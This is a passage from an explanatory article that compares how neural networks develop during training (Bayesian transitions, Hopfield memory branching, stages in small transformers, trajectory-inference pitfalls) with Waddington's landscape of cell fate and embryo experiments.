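This is about 1.8 at n = 500, so the pentagon is about six times as probable as the hexagon. It crosses zero at n ≈ 601 and falls to about −1.8 by n = 700, where the hexagon is about six times as probable as the pentagon.

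Chen and colleagues then sampled weights from the posterior, using ten random datasets for each value of n. The main shift from pentagon to hexagon came between 600 and 700 examples, which is close agreement for a formula that is exact only as n becomes very large. However, the constants are approximate, because they include only the prior's preference for small weights and the pentagon's value is a lower bound. Without the constants, the predicted change would come at about 445 examples.

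Here n is the size of the dataset, and each value of n requires a separate inference over every setting of the weights. The favoured solution therefore changes with n without a ball rolling from one solution to the other, and probability can shift to the hexagon however high the ground between them is. In an SGD run on a fixed dataset, by contrast, n stays the same while one network moves through parameter space.

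Chen and colleagues used SGD to train networks on 1,000 examples, starting from noisy versions of four-sided solutions. Some runs paused at one solution and then dropped to another, including from four sides to five. They never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the formula makes the hexagon more than 1,000 times as probable at n = 1,000. They suggest that this transition may be possible but very unlikely in any one training step.

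In every transition that the SGD runs made, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, as in a Bayesian transition. Chen and colleagues therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that for each transition in training there is a Bayesian transition between the same solutions. Their free-energy calculations supported this for most of the transitions they observed and were inconclusive for two. The free-energy formula does not require SGD to follow the Bayesian order.

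The pentagon also matches a cell's choice of fate more closely than the twin valleys of the two-parameter network do. A pentagon can leave out any one of the six inputs. The six versions have the same loss because the inputs are interchangeable in the data, but they compute different functions because each fails on a different input. Equal loss can therefore come from a symmetry of the data or of the network, but only a symmetry of the network guarantees the same function.

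### What a plot of the loss leaves out

Researchers usually draw a loss landscape by choosing one or two directions through a trained network's weights and plotting the loss along them. Hoogland and colleagues warned that random directions usually miss the directions along which the loss stays level.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and its loss has a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and is flat in the other 900. A random direction is a mixture of all 1,000, and about a tenth of its squared length usually lies in the curved ones. A plot of the loss along a random direction therefore shows a curvature of about 0.1, which typically varies by only 0.013 from one random direction to another. A second network with a curvature of exactly 0.1 in every direction would produce almost identical plots, yet its local learning coefficient (LLC) is 500 and the first network's is 50. Plotting the loss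 over two random directions instead of one doesn't help distinguish the networks, because both plots show a nearly round bowl.

Random slices are still useful for comparing average curvature. Zhou and colleagues used the same random direction at every checkpoint, so their plots can show the landscape widening, but not how many directions are flat. They computed the largest curvatures separately.

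A carefully chosen slice can also make connected valleys look separate. The network with two arrows has four weights. A plot that holds the second component of each arrow at zero and varies the first components shows the original map of u and v, with two valleys separated by a ridge. Every height on the plot is correct, but the plot leaves out the half-circle path that joins the valleys at zero loss.

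## A simulated network whose memories branch like cell types

Wide networks seem to have few ridges between their solutions, but the units inside one network can still diverge during training. In a 2024 study in *Physical Review Research*, Boukacem and colleagues followed 100 units in a small simulated network. Each unit is a ball in their version of Waddington's picture. At some settings the balls roll together, pause, and split into groups, much as the cells of an embryo do.

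### How the network recognises a digit

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as valleys of an energy surface. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, it moves downhill and recovers the original. Biologists have used Hopfield networks to model cells, with cell types as the stored patterns, and *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) reviews this work. In these models the stored patterns stay fixed while the state of the cell moves. Boukacem and colleagues instead study how the patterns move while the network is learning them.

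They use a generalized Hopfield network, a design that Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield trained to classify pictures in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016). The pictures are handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, each with 784 pixels whose values range from −1 to 1. A stored pattern, or memory, is also a list of 784 numbers, so it can be viewed as a picture. Each memory also has ten labels between −1 and 1, one for each digit from 0 to 9, which count for or against that digit.

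To classify a picture σ, the network first multiplies each pixel by the corresponding number in a memory M and adds up the results. This gives the match M·σ, which is 784 for two identical pictures made only of 1s and −1s. The network divides the match by a temperature T and raises the result to the power n, or replaces it with zero if it is negative. It then adds up the votes of all the memories, so the score for digit d is

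g(Σ l_d F(M·σ/T)), where F(x) = xⁿ for x > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here l_d is a memory's label for digit d, and g squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The target is 1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine. Gradient descent adjusts the memories and labels to bring the scores closer to these targets. The memories are also rescaled to a standard size at every epoch (one pass through the training pictures).

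The exponent n controls how much the best matches dominate. If one memory matches a picture at 0.9 and another at 0.8, the first counts 1.4 times as much when n = 3 and 34 times as much when n = 30.

Temperature here sets how good a match must be to affect the score. Unlike temperature in Fassoni's model of cells, it has nothing to do with random kicks. Boukacem and colleagues report it as T_r = T/784. With n = 30 and T_r = 0.85, a perfect match contributes 131 to the sum and an 80 per cent match contributes 0.16. At T_r = 1, the contributions are 1 and 0.001.

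### Spreading out or splitting

The main runs use 100 memories and 200 pictures, 20 of each digit. At n = 3 and T_r = 0.85, the memories spread towards most digits at the same time. At first the network recognises only 1s. Around epoch 370 it begins to recognise some examples of almost every digit, and it then improves on all of them.

At n = 30 the memories stay nearly identical for hundreds of epochs. They first look like a 1, then change together into a mixture, typically of 1 and 9. The group then splits, with some memories returning to 1s and the others becoming a mixture of 4, 7 and 9, which splits again later. In one run, the memories that end up as 3s and 5s are still identical at epoch 1,800.

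The splits usually happen in the same order, with the network learning 1, 4 and 9 first, then 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 and 8, and finally 0 and 2. This order varies somewhat with the starting values and settings, but becomes more consistent as n increases. Digits that look alike tend to separate late, as related cell types do.

The finished memories also depend on n. Each training step adds or subtracts multiples of the training pictures, so Boukacem and colleagues could write each memory as a weighted sum of those pictures. At n = 3, a memory combines many digits, some with negative weights, and looks like a smudge. At n = 30, a few pictures of one digit dominate the sum, and the memory looks like that digit. Krotov and Hopfield called the first kind of memory a feature and the second a prototype.

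Networks can also form prototypes without a high exponent. *Unsupervised prototype learning in an associative-memory network* (2017) reports memories that look like digits at an exponent of 2, in a network trained without labels. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) reports prototypes from an older learning rule that strengthens links between units that are active together. Prototypes in a trained network are therefore not evidence that its memories branched during training.

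Boukacem and colleagues first saw the branching on a flat map made with UMAP, a method that places similar pictures close together. UMAP can distort distances, so they checked the result in a simpler network trained only on 1s, 4s and 7s, where they could plot how much of each digit a memory contained. At n = 30, the memories split when they were about half 1s, and the branch without 1s split again when it was about half 4s and half 7s. At n = 3, the memories split only once, and their paths then spread out.

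UMAP placed the first of these splits among the 8s and the second among the 9s, although the network had not been trained on either digit. A mixture of 1, 4 and 7 happens to resemble an 8. Someone with only the map might have concluded that every memory is an 8 at some stage.

### Two memories and two digits

To find out why the memories pause and split, Boukacem and colleagues reduced the network to two memories and two pictures, A and B, of different digits. While the memories are identical, two numbers describe them. The first, α, is A's share of the mixture of A and B in each memory. The second, ℓ, is the label for A's digit, and −ℓ is the label for B's.

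Suppose A and B contain only 1s and −1s and agree on 80 per cent of their pixels. A memory that is an even mixture of the two has an overlap of 0.8 with each. It responds equally to both, so any label that helps with A does equal harm with B. The network can do better only if one memory moves towards A and another towards B. A higher exponent n amplifies the effect of a small move. If a memory's share of A rises from 50 to 51 per cent, it responds to A 3 per cent more strongly than to B when n = 3, but 35 per cent more strongly when n = 30.

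In the reduced network, Boukacem and colleagues drew one curve where α stops changing and another where ℓ does. The shared memory can rest where the curves cross. A training step may still lengthen or shorten the memory there, but the rescaling undoes this. The table shows the stable resting points as n increases.

| Exponent | Stable resting points | What the shared memory looks like | Label ℓ |
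|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20 | Two | Mostly one digit, with some of the other | Weak |
| n = 30 | One | An even mixture | Near zero |
| Higher n | Two | A mixture that leans towards one digit, more so as n rises | Clear |

These points are stable only while the two memories are identical. Once the memories differ slightly, the difference grows, so each point is a saddle for the full network. This explains why, in the larger runs, a group of memories gathers at a mixture and then divides.

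The number of saddles changes with n through saddle-node bifurcations, or folds. The first change, between n = 20 and n = 30, is close to a pitchfork because A and B match themselves almost equally well. Since n is fixed during any one run, these bifurcations describe differences between runs with different values of n. A split during training occurs when paths diverge at a saddle.

The two-memory network also shows where pure prototypes come from. Each memory keeps a small trace of the other picture after training if A and B are different digits, even at high n and T_r, but the trace can disappear completely if they are two pictures of the same digit. Similarly, in the full network, memories that end up as the same digit change together until late in training, and only then become different examples of it.

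### How the first saddle affects the final mix

With only two memories, one always ends up as A and the other as B, so we can't tell whether it matters which saddle they visit. Boukacem and colleagues therefore went back to 100 memories and trained them on 20 pictures each of 1s, 7s and 9s. In some runs all the memories started close to a 1, and in others close to a 7.

With T_r near 1 and n either low or high, the starting point had a large effect on which digit a memory finished as. Memories that started near a 1 went to a saddle that looked mostly like a 1, and most of them finished as 1s. Few of those that started near a 7 finished as 1s. At intermediate n, both groups went to the same mixed saddle and finished with a balance of 1s and 7s.

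The experiment changed the starting point, not the saddle directly, so the link between the saddle and the final mix is a correlation. The runs at intermediate n are a useful check, because if the starting point also influenced the final mix other than through the saddle, the two groups might have finished differently even after passing through the same saddle. These runs are also the study's best evidence of canalization, since memories with quite different starting points converged on the same course.

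### What happens at higher temperatures

Boukacem and colleagues also trained the full network on all ten digits at a range of temperatures, with n = 25. Up to a T_r of about 0.85, the finished memories include every digit. Above that, digits disappear in roughly the reverse of the order the network learns them: first 0 and 2, then 3 and 8, then 5 and 6, then 4, 7 and 9. Only 1s remain when T_r is above 1. In place of the missing digits, the network has memories that look like the first saddle.

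Boukacem and colleagues conclude that high temperature blocks the later splits and leaves memories stuck near the root of the tree. They compare this to stem cells in a dish, which can stay uncommitted indefinitely if they keep receiving the right signals. The comparison is reasonable, but each temperature is a separate training run, and no finished 0 turned back into a mixture. The result therefore concerns development that stops early rather than reverses. A memory's final appearance also cannot show whether it was permanently stuck or just very slow to leave.

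### What the branching does and does not match

Of the networks discussed so far, this one comes closest to Waddington's drawing, with shared valleys, forks in a repeatable order and distinct outcomes at the bottom. But each ball in the drawing corresponds to a single memory rather than to the whole network. In each run, the network's 79,400 adjustable numbers, counting the labels, follow a single path, while the memories together take every branch. A run is therefore again more like an embryo than a cell.

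The fate of an individual memory matters less than that of a cell, because memories, like other hidden units, are interchangeable. The number of memories on each branch can matter, and that number depended on the first saddle. The memories also influence one another. Each changes the errors that the others have to correct, so the surface under any one memory shifts as the others change.

The branching also depends on n and the temperature. At low n the memories spread out without clear steps, and at high temperature the later branches disappear. Boukacem and colleagues put the range with few saddles at n between 20 and 30 for T_r of about 0.89. They set out to make the analogy a rigorous equivalence, but their equations cover only two memories and two pictures. For larger networks they rely on simulations, which use only 200 of the 60,000 pictures in MNIST's training set.

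The implications for language models are less clear. A Hopfield network that uses an exponential instead of the power xⁿ performs the same calculation as attention in a transformer. Other researchers have found that this network can settle on single patterns or on mixtures of similar ones. Boukacem and colleagues think the mixtures may correspond to the saddles in their own network, but say it is unclear whether the mixtures would split during training.

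The most specific parallel with biology is the idea that an uncommitted state is a mixture of the states it can become. Grishechkin, Mukherjee and Karin (2024), in *Hierarchical cell identities emerge from animal gene regulatory mechanisms*, modeled how genes compete and cooperate through distant stretches of DNA called enhancers. Given only the mature types of blood cell, their model reconstructs all the known intermediate types. This supports the parallel for blood, although the possible fates of the cells in their model are already set, whereas the network's memories acquire theirs through training.

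### Larger networks

Thériault and Tantari (2025), in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, found the same kind of tree in a related network that had more than 1,600 memories at its largest. Robin Thériault also worked on the earlier study. The network's memories all have length 1, and its response is exponential. The first memories were 1s and 7s, which Thériault and Tantari attribute to these being the most common digits in the data. The 200 pictures in the earlier study contained equal numbers of every digit, so the early 1s there must have another cause.

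When the network was scaled up to 1,000 memories with ordinary training, many memories stayed in noisy states that did not help with classification. Accuracy was between 79 and 91 per cent, depending on how sharply the memories responded. A modified loss, which treats the data as noisier than they are, produced cleaner memories and raised accuracy to 96 per cent.

Thériault and Tantari also proved a more general version of the two-memory result. If one copies some of the memories in a trained network and gives each original and its copy half the original's weight, the larger network is at a resting point. When the response is sharp enough, this point is a saddle. The proof explains why groups of identical memories tend to split, but not the order in which they split.

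They used this result to speed up training. Their program trains a small network, copies its memories, pushes the copies off the saddle and continues training. With this method, training time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of memories instead of in proportion to it, and accuracy was about the same or slightly better. The speedup was less useful for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, because extra memories hardly improved accuracy there.

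Thériault and Tantari suggest comparing this copying with cell division. In their program, a ball splits into two, which Waddington's single ball could not do. Ordinary training has no copying step because all the memories are there from the start.

Besides Hopfield networks, Thériault and Tantari list other models with tree-shaped learning curves, including Gaussian mixtures, a statistical method that describes data as overlapping clusters. These models all have interchangeable parts that start out alike and become different as they fit the data. This makes the tree's resemblance to biology less surprising, but it gives researchers a reason to look for trees in other networks with interchangeable units.

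## Trajectories read from cell snapshots and training checkpoints

Biologists can seldom follow one cell as it changes, the way Waddington's picture follows a rolling ball. Their main tool, single-cell RNA sequencing, shows which genes are active in each cell by counting RNA copies of thousands of genes, but they have to break the cell open to reach the RNA. *Simulation-free Structure Learning for Stochastic Population Dynamics* (El Rimawi-Fine, Stecklov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same cell therefore can't be measured twice. An experiment measures a different group of cells at each time, with no record of which early cell would have become which later one.

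Saving a checkpoint doesn't alter a neural network, so the checkpoints of a training run follow one network from start to finish. But a single run doesn't show what else the network could have become.

### Many motions fit one snapshot

Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018) argue in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* that several different kinds of motion could have produced any measured distribution of cell states. The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. If P is the density of cells at a state, F the drift there and D the strength of the noise, then

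∂P/∂t = −∇·(FP − D∇P) + RP.

The term in brackets is the flux. R is the rate at which cells in a given state divide, minus the rate at which they die or leave. In a tissue that renews itself steadily, the left side is zero. The snapshot provides P, which leaves one equation with three unknowns, F, D and R.

Suppose cells mature along a line from 0 to 1 without noise, and a snapshot shows them evenly spread. Three different processes could produce this snapshot. New cells may enter at 0 and move to 1 at a speed of 1, or they may enter at 1 and move the other way. They may also enter at 0 and divide as they go, with R = 1, while their speed rises from 1 to 2. In the third case, two cells leave for each one that enters, and each takes 0.69 units of time to cross instead of 1.

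Unknown death rates also distort estimates of the odds of each fate. If a snapshot contains equal numbers of two mature types, but one lives for nine days and the other for one day, only 10 per cent of new cells are becoming the long-lived type.

Circulation is just as hard to see. The whirlpool discussed earlier has the same round bowl, and therefore the same steady-state snapshot, at every speed of rotation. A steady-state snapshot also doesn't show how fast the process runs, because multiplying F, D and R by the same number leaves the steady state unchanged. The presence of early and late cells in one sample also needs an explanation. In an embryo, some cells may lag behind others, but *Studying stochastic systems biology of the cell with single-cell genomics data* notes that this explanation would not suit a process that runs continuously.

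Weinreb and colleagues state the missing assumptions and then solve the equation. *A comprehensive single cell transcriptional landscape of human hematopoietic progenitors* applies their method to the cells that produce human blood. In one dataset, the researchers gave negative values of R to the five cells most typical of each fate, and gave all the other cells the same positive value to balance them. They set D to 1, then adjusted the exit rates until the five most stem-like cells had almost equal chances of every fate. The equal odds at the top of the tree were therefore an input. The researchers wanted to learn which fates share a route for longest, and they had not fixed that in advance.

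Errors in R carry over into any landscape computed this way. *Quantifying pluripotency landscape of cell differentiation from scRNA-seq data* defines the height as −D ln P plus a correction for birth and death. For the evenly spread cells on the line, −D ln P is constant, so the entire slope comes from the correction.

### Adding time and ancestry

A series of snapshots restores some of the missing information. Schiebinger, Shu and colleagues measured about 315,000 mouse cells, sampled at half-day intervals over 18 days, while connective-tissue cells were turning into stem cells (*Optimal-Transport Analysis of Single-Cell Gene Expression Identifies Developmental Trajectories in Reprogramming*, 2019). Their method, Waddington-OT, matches the cells in each snapshot to likely descendants in the next by minimizing the total squared movement, after allowing for estimated rates of growth and death.

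For example, suppose two cells are at 0 and 10 in one snapshot, and two are at 4 and 6 in the next. If 0 is matched with 4 and 10 with 6, the squared distances add up to 4² + 4² = 32. If 0 is matched with 6 and 10 with 4, they add up to 72. The method minimizes this sum, so it selects the paths that don't cross. If the cells did cross, the result is wrong, and the best way to avoid this error is to take snapshots close together. Schiebinger and colleagues checked the method by predicting snapshots they had left out. They also used it to identify a gene regulator and a signalling protein that might help reprogramming, and both helped in experiments.

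*Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (Lavenant et al., 2021) later replaced the separate matchings with one calculation over all the time points, and proved that this can recover the true trajectories for a class of random processes. In that class, the drift is always the downhill slope of some potential, which may change with time. The proof is useful to someone who already has reason to believe in a landscape, but it isn't evidence for one, because it rules out circulation from the start.

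RNA velocity finds a trace of time inside each cell. A fresh RNA copy contains stretches that the cell soon cuts out, a step called splicing. If u is the number of unspliced copies of a gene and s the number of spliced ones, then

ds/dt = βu − γs,

where β is the rate of splicing and γ the rate of decay. With both rates at 1, a cell with 12 unspliced and 8 spliced copies is gaining spliced copies at a rate of 4. La Manno, Soldatov and colleagues introduced the method in *RNA velocity of single cells* (2018) to predict changes over the next few hours.

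But analysts have to estimate the rates from the same snapshot. The 2018 method assumed that splicing and decay cancelled out in some cells. Bergen, Lange and colleagues (2020) removed this assumption in *Generalizing RNA velocity to transient cell states through dynamical modeling*, but their model still assumed that each gene had fixed splicing and decay rates and that its RNA production was either on or off. Barile, Imaz-Rosshandler and colleagues (2021) found that some genes in developing red blood cells do not fit these assumptions because their output rises sharply partway through development, which makes the computed arrows point backwards.

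DNA barcodes record ancestry directly. Weinreb's *Inference of high-dimensional dynamics/Single-cell lineage tracing* gives the limits of snapshots as the reason for using barcodes. Researchers insert a different stretch of DNA into each starting cell, and all the cell's descendants inherit it. After a few divisions, they sequence some members of each family and let the rest mature, so that they can treat sister cells as one cell observed at two times.

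*Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues, 2020) used barcodes to study blood formation and found two separate routes to the monocyte, a type of white blood cell. It also found that cells commit to a fate earlier than the leading snapshot algorithms had detected, and that sister cells share biases, not visible in their RNA, towards particular fates. On any landscape drawn from RNA measurements, two balls at the same point may therefore already be heading for different valleys, because they differ in something the RNA doesn't show, perhaps proteins or the packaging of DNA.

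A training checkpoint can record all the information that determines how the run continues. If it includes the optimizer's stored values and the order of the remaining data, a researcher can restart the run from it and get essentially the same continuation.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues could measure the same network at every checkpoint, so they had to decide where to divide a continuous record. The final version of their study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), follows two networks. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict text. The other is a regression model with about 50,000 parameters, which received input-output pairs generated by a linear rule with some noise and had to predict the next output. The rule changed from one sequence to the next,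 so the network had to infer it from the examples in each sequence, an ability called in-context learning.

To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, the researchers ran a noisy sampler through nearby weight settings and recorded the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the LLC is low. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates, plotted it against the logarithm of training time, and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve was nearly level.

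| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and uses position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Some attention heads focus on the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |
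| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess without using the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalization weights fall to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

Induction heads let a network repeat a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. The language model's vocabulary splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". After the name has appeared once, an induction head can look back from a new "D" to the earlier one and raise the probability of "urs". It relies on previous-token heads, which mark each token with the one before it. The two kinds of head were already starting to work together in LM2, the second stage of the language model's training, before any sign of this appeared in the model's outputs or attention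 patterns.

The stages in which the LLC falls are the most surprising. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, the LLC rose at every transition that lowered the loss, but in stages LM3, LR3 and LR4 it fell along with the loss. Unless its smaller terms matter, the free-energy formula favours a solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC at any size of dataset, so it doesn't explain why such a solution arrives late. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that part of the LLC's fall in the regression model occurs because many of the weights that rescale the model's signals reach zero, after which other weights that act through them no longer affect the output.

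Each network was trained five times, with different starting weights and data orders. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into two stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5, with very little variation. This is good evidence that the order is repeatable. The LLC was more informative than ordinary measures of curvature, which detected only one of the four boundaries in the regression model.

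The match between stages and behaviour is weaker evidence. The researchers drew the boundaries first and then looked for changes that coincided with them, and among many possible measurements some are likely to line up by chance. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to level the curve has to be.

The LLC also poses a theoretical problem, because it is defined only at a minimum and a network in mid-training is usually not at one. The estimates were stable when the sampler stayed close to the checkpoint, but nobody has fully explained why. Hoogland and colleagues wonder whether the sampler is measuring a potential other than the loss, one on which the moving network is always at a resting point, and they connect this idea with Waddington. If they are right, the stages are on the surface of that potential, not on the loss surface.

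Some of these changes would not have been visible in the loss curve alone. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that attention patterns in small transformers can gradually improve while the loss is flat.

### Thousands of runs on a shared route

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues compared 2,296 ways of training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They varied the architecture, size, optimizer, batch size, regularization, data augmentation and starting weights. They saved about 70 checkpoints from each run, for a total of 151,407 models.

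Mao and colleagues compared networks by their predictions, because weights from different architectures can't be compared directly. If two networks assign probabilities p and q to the classes for a picture, their distance on that picture is −ln Σ√(pq), summed over the classes. With only two classes, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.11 apart. The distance between two networks is the average over all the pictures. Since some runs are faster than others, they lined the runs up by progress, which is how far a network has come along the shortest path from "ignorance", where every class is equally likely, to "truth", where every answer is right and certain.

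The space of possible predictions has 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map captured 76 per cent of the pattern of distances between the models, and a fifty-dimensional map captured 98 per cent. For predictions on new pictures, three dimensions captured 63 per cent. Architecture affected a network's route the most, while starting weights had little effect. A large residual network followed almost the same route as a small one but moved along it faster.

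Some networks joined the usual route from far away. Mao and colleagues trained one kind of network on random labels until it had largely learned them, then switched to the true labels. Most of these networks were close to the usual route by the time their progress reached about 0.27, typically within three epochs. This resembles Waddington's homeorhesis, but the recovery was incomplete. On new pictures, the networks came near the usual route in the middle of training, then left it and finished with more errors.

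The route exists in function space, not in weight space. When Mao and colleagues examined the weights of one kind of network trained from several random starts, a few dimensions captured a smaller share of the variation with each start they added.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks' predictions share a route because all the networks learn the same easy pictures first and the same confusing ones last. This shared order would make their predictions similar at each stage even if nothing pushed a straying network back. Networks trained on random labels also followed low-dimensional routes, so the explanation can't depend entirely on learnable patterns in the labels. Mao and colleagues point to the structure of the input data and to the common starting point near ignorance. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear networks to argue that the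 cause is the low dimensionality of the task, not a lack of flexibility in the networks.

### Repeated runs of language models

Researchers have begun to repeat this kind of comparison with language models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released 45 new training runs, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and about 7,000 checkpoints. Across these runs and the original run at each size, training phases were largely consistent between seeds and sizes, though a few runs were outliers.

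In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded simple statistics of the weights throughout many training runs with different random seeds, and fitted a model that divides training into a small number of states. On some tasks, some runs passed through "detour" states that others skipped, and took longer to converge. In Waddington's landscape, such a detour would be a fork whose branches may later rejoin.

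Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) make the most literal use of embryology in *Embryology of a Language Model*, which studies a small transformer of the same kind as Hoogland and colleagues' language model. They measure how strongly each part of the network responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular piece of text. UMAP then plots each piece of text as a point, placing those with similar responses close together. As training proceeds, the cloud of points grows into a shape that Wang and colleagues call a body plan. The shape shows the induction circuit forming and includes a "spacing fin" of tokens that the network uses to count spaces.

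Researchers had already found the induction circuit by other means, so it is a useful check on the picture. But each point represents a piece of text, not a network or a cell. A split in the cloud therefore means only that the network, which again resembles a whole embryo, has started to treat two kinds of text differently.

### Curves and branches that the method creates

A random walk can look like orderly development under principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions with the most variation. For a walk with many small, independent steps in a space of very many dimensions, the kth direction accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three directions account for 61, 15 and 7 per cent, or 83 per cent in total, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

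The projected path is smooth too. Along the kth direction, the position follows cos(πkt/T), where t is time and T is the length of the walk. Plotting the first two directions against each other gives a parabola. The walk seems to head steadily one way, turn once and come back, and a reader could easily mistake the turn for the end of a stage. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved these results in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, and found similar curves when they projected the weights of real networks.

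Mao and colleagues did not use a random walk as a control, but this artefact is unlikely to explain their main result. Independent walks go off in unrelated directions, so three dimensions capture only about 26 per cent of the variance for ten walks from a common starting point, and less as more walks are added. The weights in their study behaved this way, but the predictions did not.

They also tried a map made from only four points: ignorance, truth and two averages of partly trained networks. It preserved the distances about as well as the full map, so the shared route has little more structure than a start, an end and a bend between them. A high percentage does not guarantee a faithful picture. Ordinary PCA captured 91 per cent of the variance in three dimensions, a higher figure than the earlier 76 per cent, but it exaggerated the differences between architectures.

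Even their preferred map can mislead, because separation along one of its three main axes counts negatively towards distance. Some networks that look far from the truth are therefore very close to it. The smooth curves in the pictures were drawn by hand to guide the eye. They compared routes using the full set of distances, not these curves.

Branches can also be artefacts. UMAP, for instance, placed Boukacem and colleagues' splits among digits that their smaller network was never trained on. *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* describes a stricter control that used simulated cells from four separate groups with no development connecting them. Slingshot, a widely used program, still drew a trajectory through the groups, and a second program then identified genes that appeared to change along it.

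The best check is to measure something in the full system and see whether the picture preserves it. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) trained pairs of networks, each with about 50,000 parameters, whose weights differed by at most 0.00000001 at the start. At some step sizes the gap grew exponentially, but both networks still learned the task, so successful training doesn't require nearby runs to stay close in parameter space. They then reduced each checkpoint to a single number. That number reproduced the growth rate of the gap, so it was a fair summary for this purpose.

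### What watching cannot settle

Repeated observation can show the order of events, how reliably that order recurs, and that different networks share a route. Walls are harder to detect. A run that starts at exactly x = 0 in the river valley L = 50x² − 0.1y moves straight along the river, but it would follow the same path, with the same loss at every step, on the ridge L = −50x² − 0.1y. The slightest sideways push would distinguish the two. Runs that start far apart and converge, like those that Mao and colleagues first trained on random labels, are therefore better evidence of walls than runs that start together and stay together.

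A few repeats can also miss a branch. If 45 per cent of runs would take a second route, about one in twenty sets of five runs would still miss it. With ten runs, the same is true of a route taken by 26 per cent. Hoogland and colleagues ran each network five times, so they could have missed a common alternative. If a branch needs different data, repeating the runs might never reveal it.

More detailed observation does not reveal causes either. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* warns that trajectories inferred from snapshots do not establish ancestry or predict how cells will respond to a disturbance. Maizels (2024), in *A dynamical perspective*, asks whether better measurements over time would be enough to capture the causes of gene regulation. Research on neural networks suggests that they would not. Hoogland and colleagues could measure every weight at every checkpoint,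 but still did not know whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour. Gopalani and Hu learned more about the causes of the loss plateau because they intervened. When they altered the attention patterns directly, the length of the plateau changed.

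## Experiments that change what shapes the surface

Waddington's second drawing suggests where to intervene to find out why a system develops as it does. It shows the hillside from below, as a sheet with ropes running from its underside to pegs in the ground. The pegs represent genes, and the ropes represent the chemical forces the genes exert. According to *Epigenetic Landscape*, a harder pull makes a lower valley.

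### Ropes that pull on one another

The ropes interact, so no single gene shapes a valley alone. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* reads the drawing this way, with the shape of the ground depending on the networks between the genes and the surface, not directly on the genes. Suppose either of two ropes can hold a valley down alone. Cutting one changes nothing, but cutting both removes the valley. A biologist who disabled one gene at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

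A single gene can still have a large effect. Bhattacharya and colleagues raised the background activity of one gene in their computed landscape for a switch with three attractors. The valley for that gene sank relative to the others, and simulated cells rolled into it. They suggest that this may be how forcing one gene to stay on can turn one type of cell into another.

### A signal that redirects an embryo's cells

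In the early mouse embryo, the signal FGF4 pushes the inner cells towards primitive endoderm instead of epiblast. In *Asynchronous fate decisions by single cells collectively ensure consistent lineage composition* (2016), Saiz, Williams and colleagues grew embryos either in a large dose of FGF4 or with a drug that blocks MEK, a protein that relays the signal inside the cell.

In untreated embryos, 55 to 60 per cent of the inner cells became primitive endoderm and the rest became epiblast. When treatment began at the eight-cell stage, FGF4 turned all the inner cells into primitive endoderm, and the drug turned them all into epiblast. Later treatment had less effect.

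| Cells in the embryo when treatment began | Inner cells still undecided | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Inner cells not yet formed | All inner cells take one fate |
| 32–64 | 50–75% | Often a few cells take the other fate |
| 64–90 | 25–50% | Many cells take the other fate |
| 90–120 | Under 25% | Weaker still |
| Over 120 | About 5% or none | Same mix as untreated embryos |

The effect faded gradually because the cells committed one at a time, and treatment redirected only those that had not yet committed. Waddington called this capacity to respond "competence", and here it was measured in individual cells. The commitment may not always be final, since *Influence of FGF4 and BMP4 on FGFR2 dynamics* cites earlier work in which the change of fate was reversible.

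Experiments on the gene Gata6 show that two ropes, Gata6 and FGF, interact. Embryos without Gata6 form no primitive endoderm, and *Building Principles for Constructing a Mammalian Blastocyst Embryo* reports that adding FGF does not restore it. But FGF4 given to these embryos from the eight-cell stage still switches off NANOG, a gene typical of epiblast, according to *Cell differentiation events in pre-implantation mouse and bovine embryos*. FGF4 can therefore oppose the epiblast fate without Gata6, but it cannot produce primitive endoderm.

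### What holds a loss surface in shape

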